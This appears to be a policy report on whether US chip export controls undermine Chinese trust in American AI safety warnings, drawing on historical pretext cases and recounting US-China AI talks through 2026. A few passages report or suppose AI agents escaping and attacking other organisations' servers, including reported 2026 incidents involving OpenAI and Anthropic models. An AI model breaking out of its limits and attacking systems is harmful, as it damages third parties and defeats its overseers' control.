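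Suspicion should also depend on what is proposed. A common speed limit on AI development would keep China behind, so it looks like an extension of the chip rules. A rule that every laboratory must keep its models from attacking other people's computers would burden both countries about equally. Past pretexts should make Beijing more suspicious of the speed limit, because it can more easily see how Washington would gain from it.

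Carry-over should also be stronger for claims that Beijing can't check and has little evidence about. If Chinese laboratories have seen the problem in their own models, the example of the warning suggests that Beijing will act on it however much it distrusts Washington. Suspicion is likely to do the most damage with new dangers that only the leading American laboratories' models are strong enough to reveal, and Beijing may need warnings about these dangers most.

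The effect also depends on how Beijing saw Washington's earlier conduct. When a government admits that it restricts chips to stay ahead, its rival has reason to fear its aims, and so to fear being cheated, but little reason to doubt its word. If its rival catches it using a false safety reason, its warnings directly lose credibility. Washington's stated reasons for the chip rules were mainly military, so even a Chinese official who thinks them false is doubting a claim about military security rather than AI safety, though the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", blurs the difference.

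Suspicion should matter least when a warning embarrasses the sender. If Washington used the incident channel to report that an American company's AI agents had escaped and were attacking Chinese servers, it would be admitting a failure that it had good reason to hide. A government seeking an advantage would seldom invent such a message, so Beijing could believe it without first deciding why the United States restricts chip exports.

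## What happened in earlier cases of real or suspected pretext?

The experiments on reputation used invented situations. Past cases show what people and governments did when the stakes were real, though their reasons are harder to determine. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, where the CIA used a vaccination drive as cover for spying and two economists later measured how much vaccination fell. Cases between governments are more like the situation between the United States and China, but each happened only once, so nobody can observe what those governments would have done without the suspicion.

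### A vaccination drive as cover for spying

In the summer of 2010 the CIA received intelligence that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before sending troops into a partner country, so it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive nearby. The CIA wanted to get DNA from the children in the compound and compare it with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. Afridi's health workers did not know the drive's purpose, and it is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, and on 11 July *The Guardian* revealed the CIA's role in the drive.

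As far as anyone knows, the vaccines were genuine and only the stated purpose was false. But the Pakistani Taliban had been telling parents for years that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and they could now point to a vaccinator who had worked for the CIA. A Taliban religious ruling of June 2012 cited Afridi's case as evidence that polio workers could be spies.

*In Vaccines We Trust* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured how vaccination changed, using a household survey in which interviewers checked children's vaccination cards. The main sample contained 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Pakistani parents usually decide on the first polio dose within three months of a birth. For children born after July 2011, that whole period therefore came after the exposure, while most parents of children born before March 2011 had already decided by then.

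Comparing these two groups would not be enough, because vaccination might have changed for other reasons, such as an economic downturn. So the economists also compared districts. They expected parents to be more receptive to Taliban claims where a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban had won more votes in 2008, three years before the exposure. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates an equation of this form:

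vaccinated = *β* × (born after July 2011) × (Islamist support) + district effect + birth-month effect + age effect + other controls

The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, and the birth-month effect removes changes that affected the whole country at once. The coefficient *β* is the additional change in vaccination among the later children for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support in a district. A standard deviation measures how much districts typically differ from the average.

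For the first polio dose, *β* was −0.058, so vaccination fell by 5.8 percentage points more for each step. The additional fall was 5.4 points for both measles and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Average rates were low, at 42% for polio and 28% for measles, because many children had no card that confirmed a dose. The falls were 12% to 20% of the average rates. Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to one at the 10th percentile.

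These estimates are credible only if vaccination rates would otherwise have followed the same trend in both kinds of district. Among children born too early for the exposure to matter, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no difference in trend between the more and less Islamist districts. The result also held after they controlled for local conflict, mothers' education and economic conditions. The government did not run fewer vaccination drives in the more Islamist districts. The Taliban began a campaign of killing health workers in July 2012, but the main sample ends with children born that month and excludes the tribal areas, where many of the attacks took place.

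Other behaviour is also consistent with a loss of trust. Parents in the more Islamist districts became less likely to take sick children to a formal doctor, and more mothers gave birth with a traditional attendant. Polio vaccination fell by about three percentage points more for girls than for boys at each step, as would be expected if some parents believed the sterilisation rumour, which often focused on girls.

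The Taliban's campaign against vaccines followed the exposure of the CIA's ruse too closely for the economists to separate their effects fully. Vaccination fell more in places where fewer people relied on mainstream media, which had reported the ruse but generally defended vaccines. This suggests that the news alone did less damage than the news as retold by opponents of vaccination. However, the survey of media habits dates from 2013, after the ruse was exposed, so the scandal may have changed which sources people trusted.

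The method also measures only differences between districts, so the birth-month effect would have absorbed any loss of trust shared by parents throughout Pakistan. But in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, children of the same age were about as likely to have been vaccinated after the exposure as before it. Most of the damage therefore seems to have occurred among people who were already inclined to be suspicious.

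The evidence that polio increased is weaker. Each step up in Islamist support went with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, roughly double the average, but the economists had data for only four years. By one of those years, 2014, the Taliban had also banned vaccination drives and attacked health workers, so distrust may not explain the whole increase. *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, a study of violence against polio workers, found substantial increases in attacks, deaths and injuries in Pakistan after the ruse, but the same pattern would appear if militants had been planning to attack vaccinators anyway. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* reports that only 25% of residents trusted vaccinators in the tribal areas, which the economists could not include, against 61% in areas with little conflict. Without an earlier survey, it is impossible to tell how much of that gap the CIA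 caused.

Vaccination partly recovered among children born after mid-2012. Around then, vaccinators began carrying books and videos of religious rulings that approved of vaccines, and local religious leaders helped with the drives. These changes may explain the recovery, though the economists did not test this. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools protested against the CIA's use of vaccination programmes as cover, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged to stop. The pledge cannot have started the recovery, which began with children born before the protest.

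### From parents to governments

Outsiders offer Pakistani parents, like Chinese officials, protection against a danger, and neither group can easily tell from experience whether it works. A vaccinated child who stays healthy, for example, might have stayed healthy anyway. The ruse used a hepatitis B vaccine, but parents also became less willing to accept vaccines against other diseases and to consult doctors at all. This is the clearest measurement of suspicion spreading from one claim to others.

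Suspicion should affect Beijing less than it affected the parents, for two reasons. Beijing can ask its own scientists to examine an American claim, whereas a parent cannot test a vaccine. Beijing would also suffer much of the damage if it ignored a true warning about its own laboratories' models. A family that refuses a polio vaccine rarely sees any harm, since the virus paralyzes only about one in 200 infected children.

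Propaganda might also work differently in China. The Taliban spread their claims through sermons and illegal radio while the mainstream media contradicted them. The Chinese state directs the country's main media, so few outlets could contradict it if it promoted suspicion of American safety claims. But it could also drop the subject when it wanted an agreement, which the Taliban had no reason to do. Beijing therefore has some control over how suspicious the Chinese public is, although officials may also come to believe their own claims.

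The comparison is also limited because the CIA used a health measure as cover, while American chip restrictions are not a safety programme. Even if their military justification were false, nobody would have misused an AI safety test. An equivalent deception would be an American evaluator using a joint safety test to steal a Chinese model's weights. The closest precedent between governments is the use of UN weapons inspections in Iraq for espionage.

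### Libya and the vetoes on Syria

On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's government was fighting a rebellion. Russia and China had reservations but abstained, which allowed resolution 1973 to pass. Supporters saw it as a success for the "responsibility to protect", a principle UN members endorsed in 2005. It holds that other countries should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Gareth Evans, one of the principle's originators, called the intervention "a textbook case", as Garwood-Gowers (2013) recounts in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Arab Spring*.

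NATO's air campaign helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and critics concluded that protecting civilians had been a pretext for regime change. In 2016 a House of Commons committee found that the British government had "failed to identify that the threat to civilians was overstated", according to Salon (2016). This finding is damaging, but it does not prove pretext, because failing to notice an exaggeration is different from inventing a reason. Governments may also have intervened to protect civilians and decided only later that this required removing Gaddafi.

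On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a European draft resolution on Syria, whose government was violently suppressing protests. The draft condemned the repression and said the Security Council would consider its options after 30 days, including measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and other non-military steps. Nine members voted for it and four abstained.

The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria "apart from the Libyan experience", according to the summary in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011). He complained that NATO had turned an arms embargo on Libya into a naval blockade. South Africa, which abstained, said the Council should take no part in a "hidden agenda for regime change". The American ambassador, Susan Rice, replied that the draft had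 nothing to do with Libya, and called the comparison a ruse by countries that would rather sell arms to Syria.

The draft did not authorise force, so Russia's stated fear was about what might come next. Russia had asked for a clause ruling out foreign military interference, and the sponsors refused. President Dmitry Medvedev took this to mean that they were "not excluding a repetition of the Libyan scenario", according to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011). Accepting the clause would have tested his sincerity. If Russia had still vetoed the draft, Libya could hardly have been its reason, and if it had abstained, suspicion would look like a real obstacle that the clause had removed. But the sponsors may have refused without planning an invasion, for example to keep the threat of force in reserve to restrain the Syrian government.

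The international relations scholar Alex Bellamy argued in *Libyan Case a Red Herring in Syria Dilemma* (Global Observatory, 2014) that the UN Security Council would probably have failed on Syria even without the Libya intervention. He noted that Russia invoked Libya inconsistently, citing it prominently with its first veto, omitting it when explaining its second in February 2012, and raising it most forcefully with its third later that year. Brazil, India and Pakistan had also criticised the NATO operation, yet each at times supported drafts on Syria that Russia and China vetoed. Bellamy reasoned that if Libya had been decisive, other critics of the operation should have voted as Russia did.

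Bellamy also found that the Council invoked the responsibility to protect four times in the 65 months before its first resolution on Libya in February 2011. In the 33 months after resolution 1973, it did so in ten resolutions, on countries including Mali, Yemen and South Sudan. The Council had therefore not abandoned the principle, but this doesn't show that Russia and China would still have let others use force against an unwilling government, because the Council can invoke the principle without authorising force.

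China and Russia had also cast joint vetoes before Libya, to protect Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, according to *Reading the Veto on Syria*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA. Their abstention on Libya was therefore the exception that needs explaining, and they returned to their earlier practice when they vetoed resolutions on Syria. Russia also had its own reasons for caring about Syria. Rice pointed to arms sales, and Churkin to fear that the collapse of Bashar al-Assad's government would destabilise the region.

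Libya probably still had some effect. Russia and China had allowed force against Gaddafi, but less than seven months later they vetoed a draft resolution on Syria that threatened only to consider sanctions. South Africa, which had no comparable stake in Syria, gave its suspicion as a reason for abstaining, though the draft would have passed without South Africa's vote if not for the vetoes. Evans later said that the consensus behind the principle had "simply evaporated" amid the recriminations over Libya. But none of this shows that Russia would have abstained if NATO had kept more closely to protecting civilians.

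In China's case, the public record suggests that Libya did not drive the October veto on Syria. The Chinese ambassador, Li Baodong, attributed the veto to the principle of non-interference and the risk that sanctions would make matters worse. Bellamy found that as of January 2014 China had not raised Libya in its formal statements to the Council on Syria. Chinese diplomats may have had Libya in mind and preferred to cite a principle, but China could have used the suspected pretext as a public excuse if it had wanted to.

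### Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses

Indonesia's dispute with the World Health Organization (WHO) was about who benefits from a safety measure. For about fifty years, laboratories working with the WHO had analysed flu samples from many countries, mainly in Asia, to monitor dangerous strains and help manufacturers choose vaccines. Indonesia, which was among the countries hit hardest by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples late in 2006, reportedly after an Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to the WHO.

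The WHO then acknowledged that patents had been sought on modified versions of samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them, according to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*. Indonesia argued that poor countries were giving away viruses that companies in rich countries used to make products the poor countries couldn't afford. The monitoring was a real health measure that also supplied companies with free material, so the motives were mixed. Indonesia could object to the arrangement without believing that the health reason was false.

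Indonesia also did not deny the danger. It withheld samples that other countries wanted, as leverage to get better access to the resulting vaccines. It resumed some sharing in September 2007, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* warned soon afterwards that the underlying dispute remained. Many developing countries backed Indonesia, and WHO members agreed to create a stockpile of H5N1 vaccine. By 2010 they still had no agreed system for sharing viruses and benefits, as *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* reported. They adopted one, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in 2011. The same question remained contentious in the later talks on a pandemic treaty, according to *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* (LMICs are low- and middle-income countries).

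The evidence that the grievance caused the refusal is fairly good. Indonesia refused after a specific event and asked for remedies that matched its complaint, and governments then spent four years negotiating over them. There is no comparison group, and because Indonesia's samples were valuable, it had an incentive to bargain whether or not it felt wronged. But a government that only wanted an excuse to leave the system would have had no reason to negotiate terms for returning.

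Indonesia withheld its H5N1 samples even though an epidemic threatened its own people. Better evidence that the virus was dangerous would have strengthened Indonesia's position by making the samples more valuable. Persuading Beijing that an AI danger is real might likewise fail to secure its cooperation if its complaint is about access. But Beijing has less to withhold, because an American laboratory can study most AI dangers on its own models, whereas other countries could not easily monitor Indonesian viruses without Indonesian samples.

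### An open embargo alongside arms control

The strongest evidence against the idea that technology restrictions spoil cooperation on safety comes from the Cold War. From January 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its lists covered weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. While CoCom operated, Washington and Moscow concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements in 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

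The allies loosened the embargo over time. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimates that the number of controlled items fell from 285 in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976. It also reports that the value of exceptions the allies approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. But computers remained among the goods they controlled most often, and the United States had the longest and strictest national list.

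Washington openly used its embargo to limit Soviet power. Until the end of 1969, American law allowed the president to block exports that would add to the "military or economic potential" of a threatening country. Yungblyud and Ilyin (2023), in *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente*, conclude that the controls on advanced goods were always meant to curb Soviet scientific and technical progress. A Chinese official who accused Washington of containment today would be describing a policy that American law explicitly allowed during those years.

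This openness may have kept the embargo from discrediting arms control. Moscow knew that its American rival wanted it weaker, and every refused export licence confirmed this. But Washington had not claimed that it was withholding computers for the Soviet people's safety, so a refused licence gave Moscow little reason to think that Washington would lie about nuclear fallout.

A trade dispute from the 1970s provides a rough test. In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that promised normal American tariffs on Soviet goods. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then won an amendment that denied those tariffs to countries that restricted emigration, as the Soviet Union did for Jews. The Soviet government saw the amendment as interference in its affairs. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated with both sides, later said that Jackson's people "didn't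 want an agreement, they wanted the issue". Kissinger was hardly neutral, since his policy had lost, but his remark implies that the demand was partly a pretext.

Moscow cancelled the 1972 trade agreement after Congress passed the amendment in December 1974, but it stayed in the arms agreements and signed a second strategic arms agreement in 1979. Moscow kept cooperating on nuclear weapons even though it had grounds to doubt the American reason, so openness cannot be the whole explanation. The damage did extend beyond trade, though. Yungblyud and Ilyin date the end of the best period of détente to the amendment, and argue that weak economic ties left the relationship unable to withstand the confrontation of the early 1980s. They do not show that more trade would have prevented the confrontation, and by the end of the 1970s the two countries were also quarrelling over missiles in Europe.

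Arms control also had the advantage that both countries could see the danger for themselves, so Moscow did not have to take an American warning on trust. The test ban grew out of public alarm over fallout from thermonuclear tests, and the Soviet Union had proposed a ban in 1955, eight years before the treaty, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009). Satellites later let each side count the other's missile silos, which made the SALT limits easier to check.

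Soviet leaders also wanted the agreements for their own reasons. To them, détente meant that the United States recognized the Soviet Union as a superpower, and Leonid Brezhnev treated it as a personal project. According to Sokov (2019), in *Arms Control During Detente*, Brezhnev confronted his own military over the framework for the second SALT agreement at the Vladivostok summit in 1974. The quarrel over trade did not stop him, even though Congress was then close to passing the Jackson-Vanik amendment.

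Washington also used the embargo to encourage cooperation. Nixon and Kissinger withheld trade when they disliked Soviet conduct and allowed it when they approved of that conduct, a practice they called linkage. In 1970 the administration pressed the Ford Motor Company to abandon its plan to help build a Soviet vehicle plant. After a breakthrough in the SALT talks in May 1971, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that Nixon had approved $200 million in sales of metalworking machines. The embargo may therefore have given Moscow a small reason to reach agreements, though Moscow had stronger ones.

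Moscow also had less to lose from an embargo than Beijing does from chip restrictions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that neither the Soviet Union nor China sought open trade with the West at the time. But Chinese companies built their AI industry on American chips before Washington restricted their export.

China's conduct in the Cold War is a reason not to take too much comfort from the Soviet example. China was under the same embargo as the Soviet Union and faced stricter controls until 1957. In 1963 it refused to join the test ban and denounced it as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. China had not yet tested a bomb, so a ban on atmospheric tests would have obstructed its programme, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out hundreds of tests. The embargo was equally open towards both communist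 countries, but the treaty suited the Soviet Union and would have held China back.

Chinese officials could object to a shared speed limit on AI for the same reason. The test ban also shows that a country may call a proposal a trick because of what it would lose by accepting, rather than because of the proposer's past conduct.

The table compares the cases. In the Cold War row, "pretext" refers to the embargo rather than the arms treaties.

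| Case | Who had to trust whom | Independent evidence | Was the pretext proven? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA vaccination drive, Pakistan, 2011 | Parents had to trust vaccinators and the health service | Ample evidence that vaccines work, but parents could not check it themselves | Yes | Vaccination fell by 23–39% in the most Islamist districts relative to the least, then partly recovered |
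| Libya, then Syria, 2011–12 | Russia, China and other Council members had to trust Western governments not to go beyond a resolution | Repression in Syria was visible, but Western intentions were not | No; the committee found an overstated threat, not a deliberate falsehood | Russia and China vetoed drafts on Syria, perhaps as they would have done anyway |
| Indonesia and H5N1, 2006–11 | Indonesia had to trust the WHO system and vaccine makers to share the benefits | Yes, the disease was killing Indonesians, and the patent applications were on record | No; the health purpose was real, but companies also profited | Indonesia withheld samples, then governments negotiated a sharing system |
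| CoCom and Soviet-American arms control, 1950–87 | Washington and Moscow had to trust each other to keep arms limits | Yes, from measurements of fallout and, later, satellites | No pretext to prove, because the embargo's purpose was openly hostile | The two governments agreed on a test ban, strategic arms limits and the removal of a class of missiles |

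## Have Washington and Beijing made AI safety agreements while the restrictions stood?

They have, though the agreements are small. Since October 2022 the two governments have held several rounds of talks on AI, made one joint statement about nuclear weapons, and set up a dialogue and an incident channel. None of this requires either country to hold back a model or let outsiders examine one.

There is no earlier period to compare this with, because BIS issued the first chip rule eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when governments had hardly begun to discuss the dangers of advanced AI with one another. The history of the talks can therefore show whether the restrictions prevent all agreement, but not how much more the two governments would have agreed on without them.

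| Talks | Result | Restrictions around that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Promise of government talks on AI | BIS had tightened the chip rules four weeks earlier |
| May 2024, Geneva | Exchange of views only | Washington announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors the same day |
| November 2024, Lima | Statement that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | BIS tightened the chip rules 16 days later |
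| May 2026, Beijing | Promise to resume the dialogue | H200 sales allowed since January, under conditions |
| September 2026, Washington | Regular dialogue and incident channel | American agencies had accused Chinese developers of distillation earlier that month |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans involved in major military decisions, according to the Americans | BIS had issued the remote-access rule three days earlier |

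### Talks under Biden

On 1 November 2023, two weeks after BIS revised the chip rules, China joined the United States and other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration said that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would talk about AI.

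After the Woodside meeting, the White House said that government talks on AI would address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety, while the Chinese foreign ministry listed the dialogue without stating its purpose. The ministry also reported that Xi had called the suppression of Chinese technology a move to contain China's development. The White House reported that Biden would continue to keep advanced American technology from being used against American security. The two leaders agreed to the talks despite their disagreement over the restrictions.

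The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council, and a State Department envoy led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. Both governments called the discussion constructive. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said that they had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither side announced a joint measure.

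The Geneva talks are the clearest case of the restrictions intruding on a safety meeting. China's account of Jake Sullivan's visit in August 2024 mentioned a second round "at an appropriate time", but none took place before Biden left office in January 2025. Suspicion may have been one reason. The approaching American election was another, since Beijing had little to gain from negotiating details with officials who might soon be gone.

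In March of that year, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI at the UN General Assembly, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities. In September, however, China declined to endorse a "blueprint for action" on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two published accounts of this statement are almost identical, and both include a sentence that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither government withdrew the statement when BIS tightened the chip rules in December and Beijing responded with its ban on metal exports.

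### When Beijing suspends talks

In September 2021 John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, visited China and spoke by video with Wang Yi, the foreign minister. Washington hoped to cooperate with Beijing on climate change despite their other disputes. Wang replied that the Americans wanted climate to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would eventually turn to desert too, meaning that cooperation on a shared danger could not last while the rest of the relationship was bad.

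This is an explicit threat of carry-over, and Beijing has acted on it. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drug trafficking. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation over US arms sales to Taiwan, only eight months after the first round.

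Taiwan was the stated reason in both cases, and Beijing has not suspended talks in the same way over chips. When BIS issued the first chip rule on 7 October 2022, two months after Pelosi's visit, the climate talks were already suspended, and Beijing could have prolonged the suspension in protest. Instead, Biden and Xi agreed on 14 November to resume them. Beijing has usually answered chip rules with export limits of its own, such as those on metals and rare earths. It may find those more effective than suspending talks, or it may care more about Taiwan than about chips.

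The suspensions were also less complete than Wang's image suggests. Two months after he spoke to Kerry, the two countries issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow, although Washington had not satisfied his wider complaints. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came four months after Beijing stopped the arms control talks. Beijing apparently sees a difference between a sentence that the two presidents can announce and regular meetings that it can cancel to make a point.

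Such habits matter more for an incident channel than for a dialogue, because the channel has to work when relations are worst. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. If an American laboratory's AI agents attacked Chinese networks during a crisis over Taiwan, an official in Beijing might leave an American warning unanswered for the same reason, even if he had no particular opinion about chip rules.

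### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the AI dialogue. At the end of the summer, as the next meeting approached, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that Western analysts thought contained China's conditions. It said that the two sides must distinguish a "genuine security threat" from competition in technology, and that if Washington wanted to talk about rules, it had to show that those rules applied equally to American companies. The post also attacked Anthropic and suggested that Washington investigate its own companies first.

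The first condition turns the complaint about pretext into a negotiating position. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accepted it as the right starting point in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and argued that Washington had mostly met the second. Washington had applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, yet it exempted Chinese open models from its framework for reviewing new models before release. Chinese models therefore faced fewer limits in the United States than American ones did, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every American safety measure is aimed at China.

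American officials also sent discouraging signals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, said on 8 September that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". The *Global Times* published its attack on Amodei's essay five days later.

On Sunday 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out the chip controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The two governments had agreed by the following Friday, twelve days after the *Global Times* editorial appeared.

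The published terms are short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the ChinaTechNews site, quotes both versions:

- The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.
- China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a communication channel for "AI incidents".

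The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text did not use it. The two versions otherwise match, which suggests that negotiators had settled the wording. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

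In early September the Center for American Progress had listed five things that the talks could achieve: an "AI red phone", a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on testing and on slowing development, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a presidential statement on the risk of losing control. The governments agreed on the phone and on another meeting. They published no definition, made no promise about research, and referred to "risks and benefits" rather than to loss of control. Beijing thus accepted a channel without getting the distinction that CCTV had demanded. But CCTV's conditions applied to talks about rules, not to a channel, so Beijing may still raise them when Washington proposes a rule.

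### Shenzhen and after

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an American audience on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

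*China Daily* replied to Bessent in an editorial on 12 November. In the version posted on the Chinese portal Sina, the newspaper saw a contradiction between Washington's calls for AI cooperation and its limits on high-technology exports. But it also wrote in the headline that dialogue and cooperation helped to control risk, and it urged the two countries to put cooperation first and keep competition within limits. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a week later as planned, despite the new remote-access rule.

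The two governments have described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The account from China's foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, and it contained no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

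Xi's reported words could cover military AI, so Beijing has not contradicted Bessent. But it has not confirmed his version either, whereas it did confirm the Lima statement in 2024. Bessent himself left the scope unclear, speaking first of "any" military decision and then of "major military actions", which covers much less. Neither government has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In late September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, the American secretary of war had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

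Trump spoke both for and against regulating AI. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. He later told reporters that he and Xi would put in place some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. These positions are consistent if he accepts limits agreed with Xi but rejects limits written by an international body. Xi prefers international rules. He had called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and Beijing has set up its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

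Bessent insisted the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He also said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Washington had curtailed remote access, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official listening would have heard him describe a safety agreement and promise continued restrictions.

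The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system (Abiri 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). This was a harder subject than exchanging practices, which was all Bessent had spoken of. An obligation on developers would be a first step towards the kind of rule that CCTV's conditions were about.

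If the round took place on schedule, it did not ease the dispute over chips. On 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry said the American rules on remote computing power and advanced chips were an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). The ministry also complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. It was responding to an American warning the day before about the risks new Chinese laws posed to foreign companies. Trump and Xi are to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia reports.

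### Why did they agree in 2026?

The summer's incidents are the most obvious explanation. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Two governments frightened by these events might set up a line for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress suggests why Beijing in particular would want one. The Communist Party's first interest is to stay in power, and an uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. The Party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American laboratory under commercial pressure than from a Chinese one it supervises. On this account, Beijing wants to hear from Washington because it distrusts American companies.

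Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents cannot explain that decision. They may explain why the September talks produced a channel and not only another meeting. But the public texts mention incidents without describing any, so it is hard to say how far alarm had spread beyond the experts who were already worried.

The trade truce explains more of the timing. Washington and Beijing agreed in October 2025 to suspend some of their trade measures, and later extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the tariff negotiations, chaired it, whereas diplomats and security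 officials had handled the AI talks in 2024. The officials who negotiate tariff cuts now also discuss AI incidents, which gives both governments a commercial reason to keep the meetings going.

This arrangement carries a risk. Beijing did not need to link chips to safety in September, but if the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could stop along with the tariff talks, however dangerous either government thinks AI is. The truce expires in January. If it lapses and the AI meetings continue, alarm about AI will look like the stronger motive.

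Both presidents also wanted results to announce from their meetings in May, September and November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes Xi welcoming Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business summit there, told Ng that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, which could also build trust. He had farm trade in mind, and named AI and chip controls among the contentious subjects. The presidents' wish for announcements does not by itself explain an agreement on AI, because they also met in South Korea in October 2025 and announced none.

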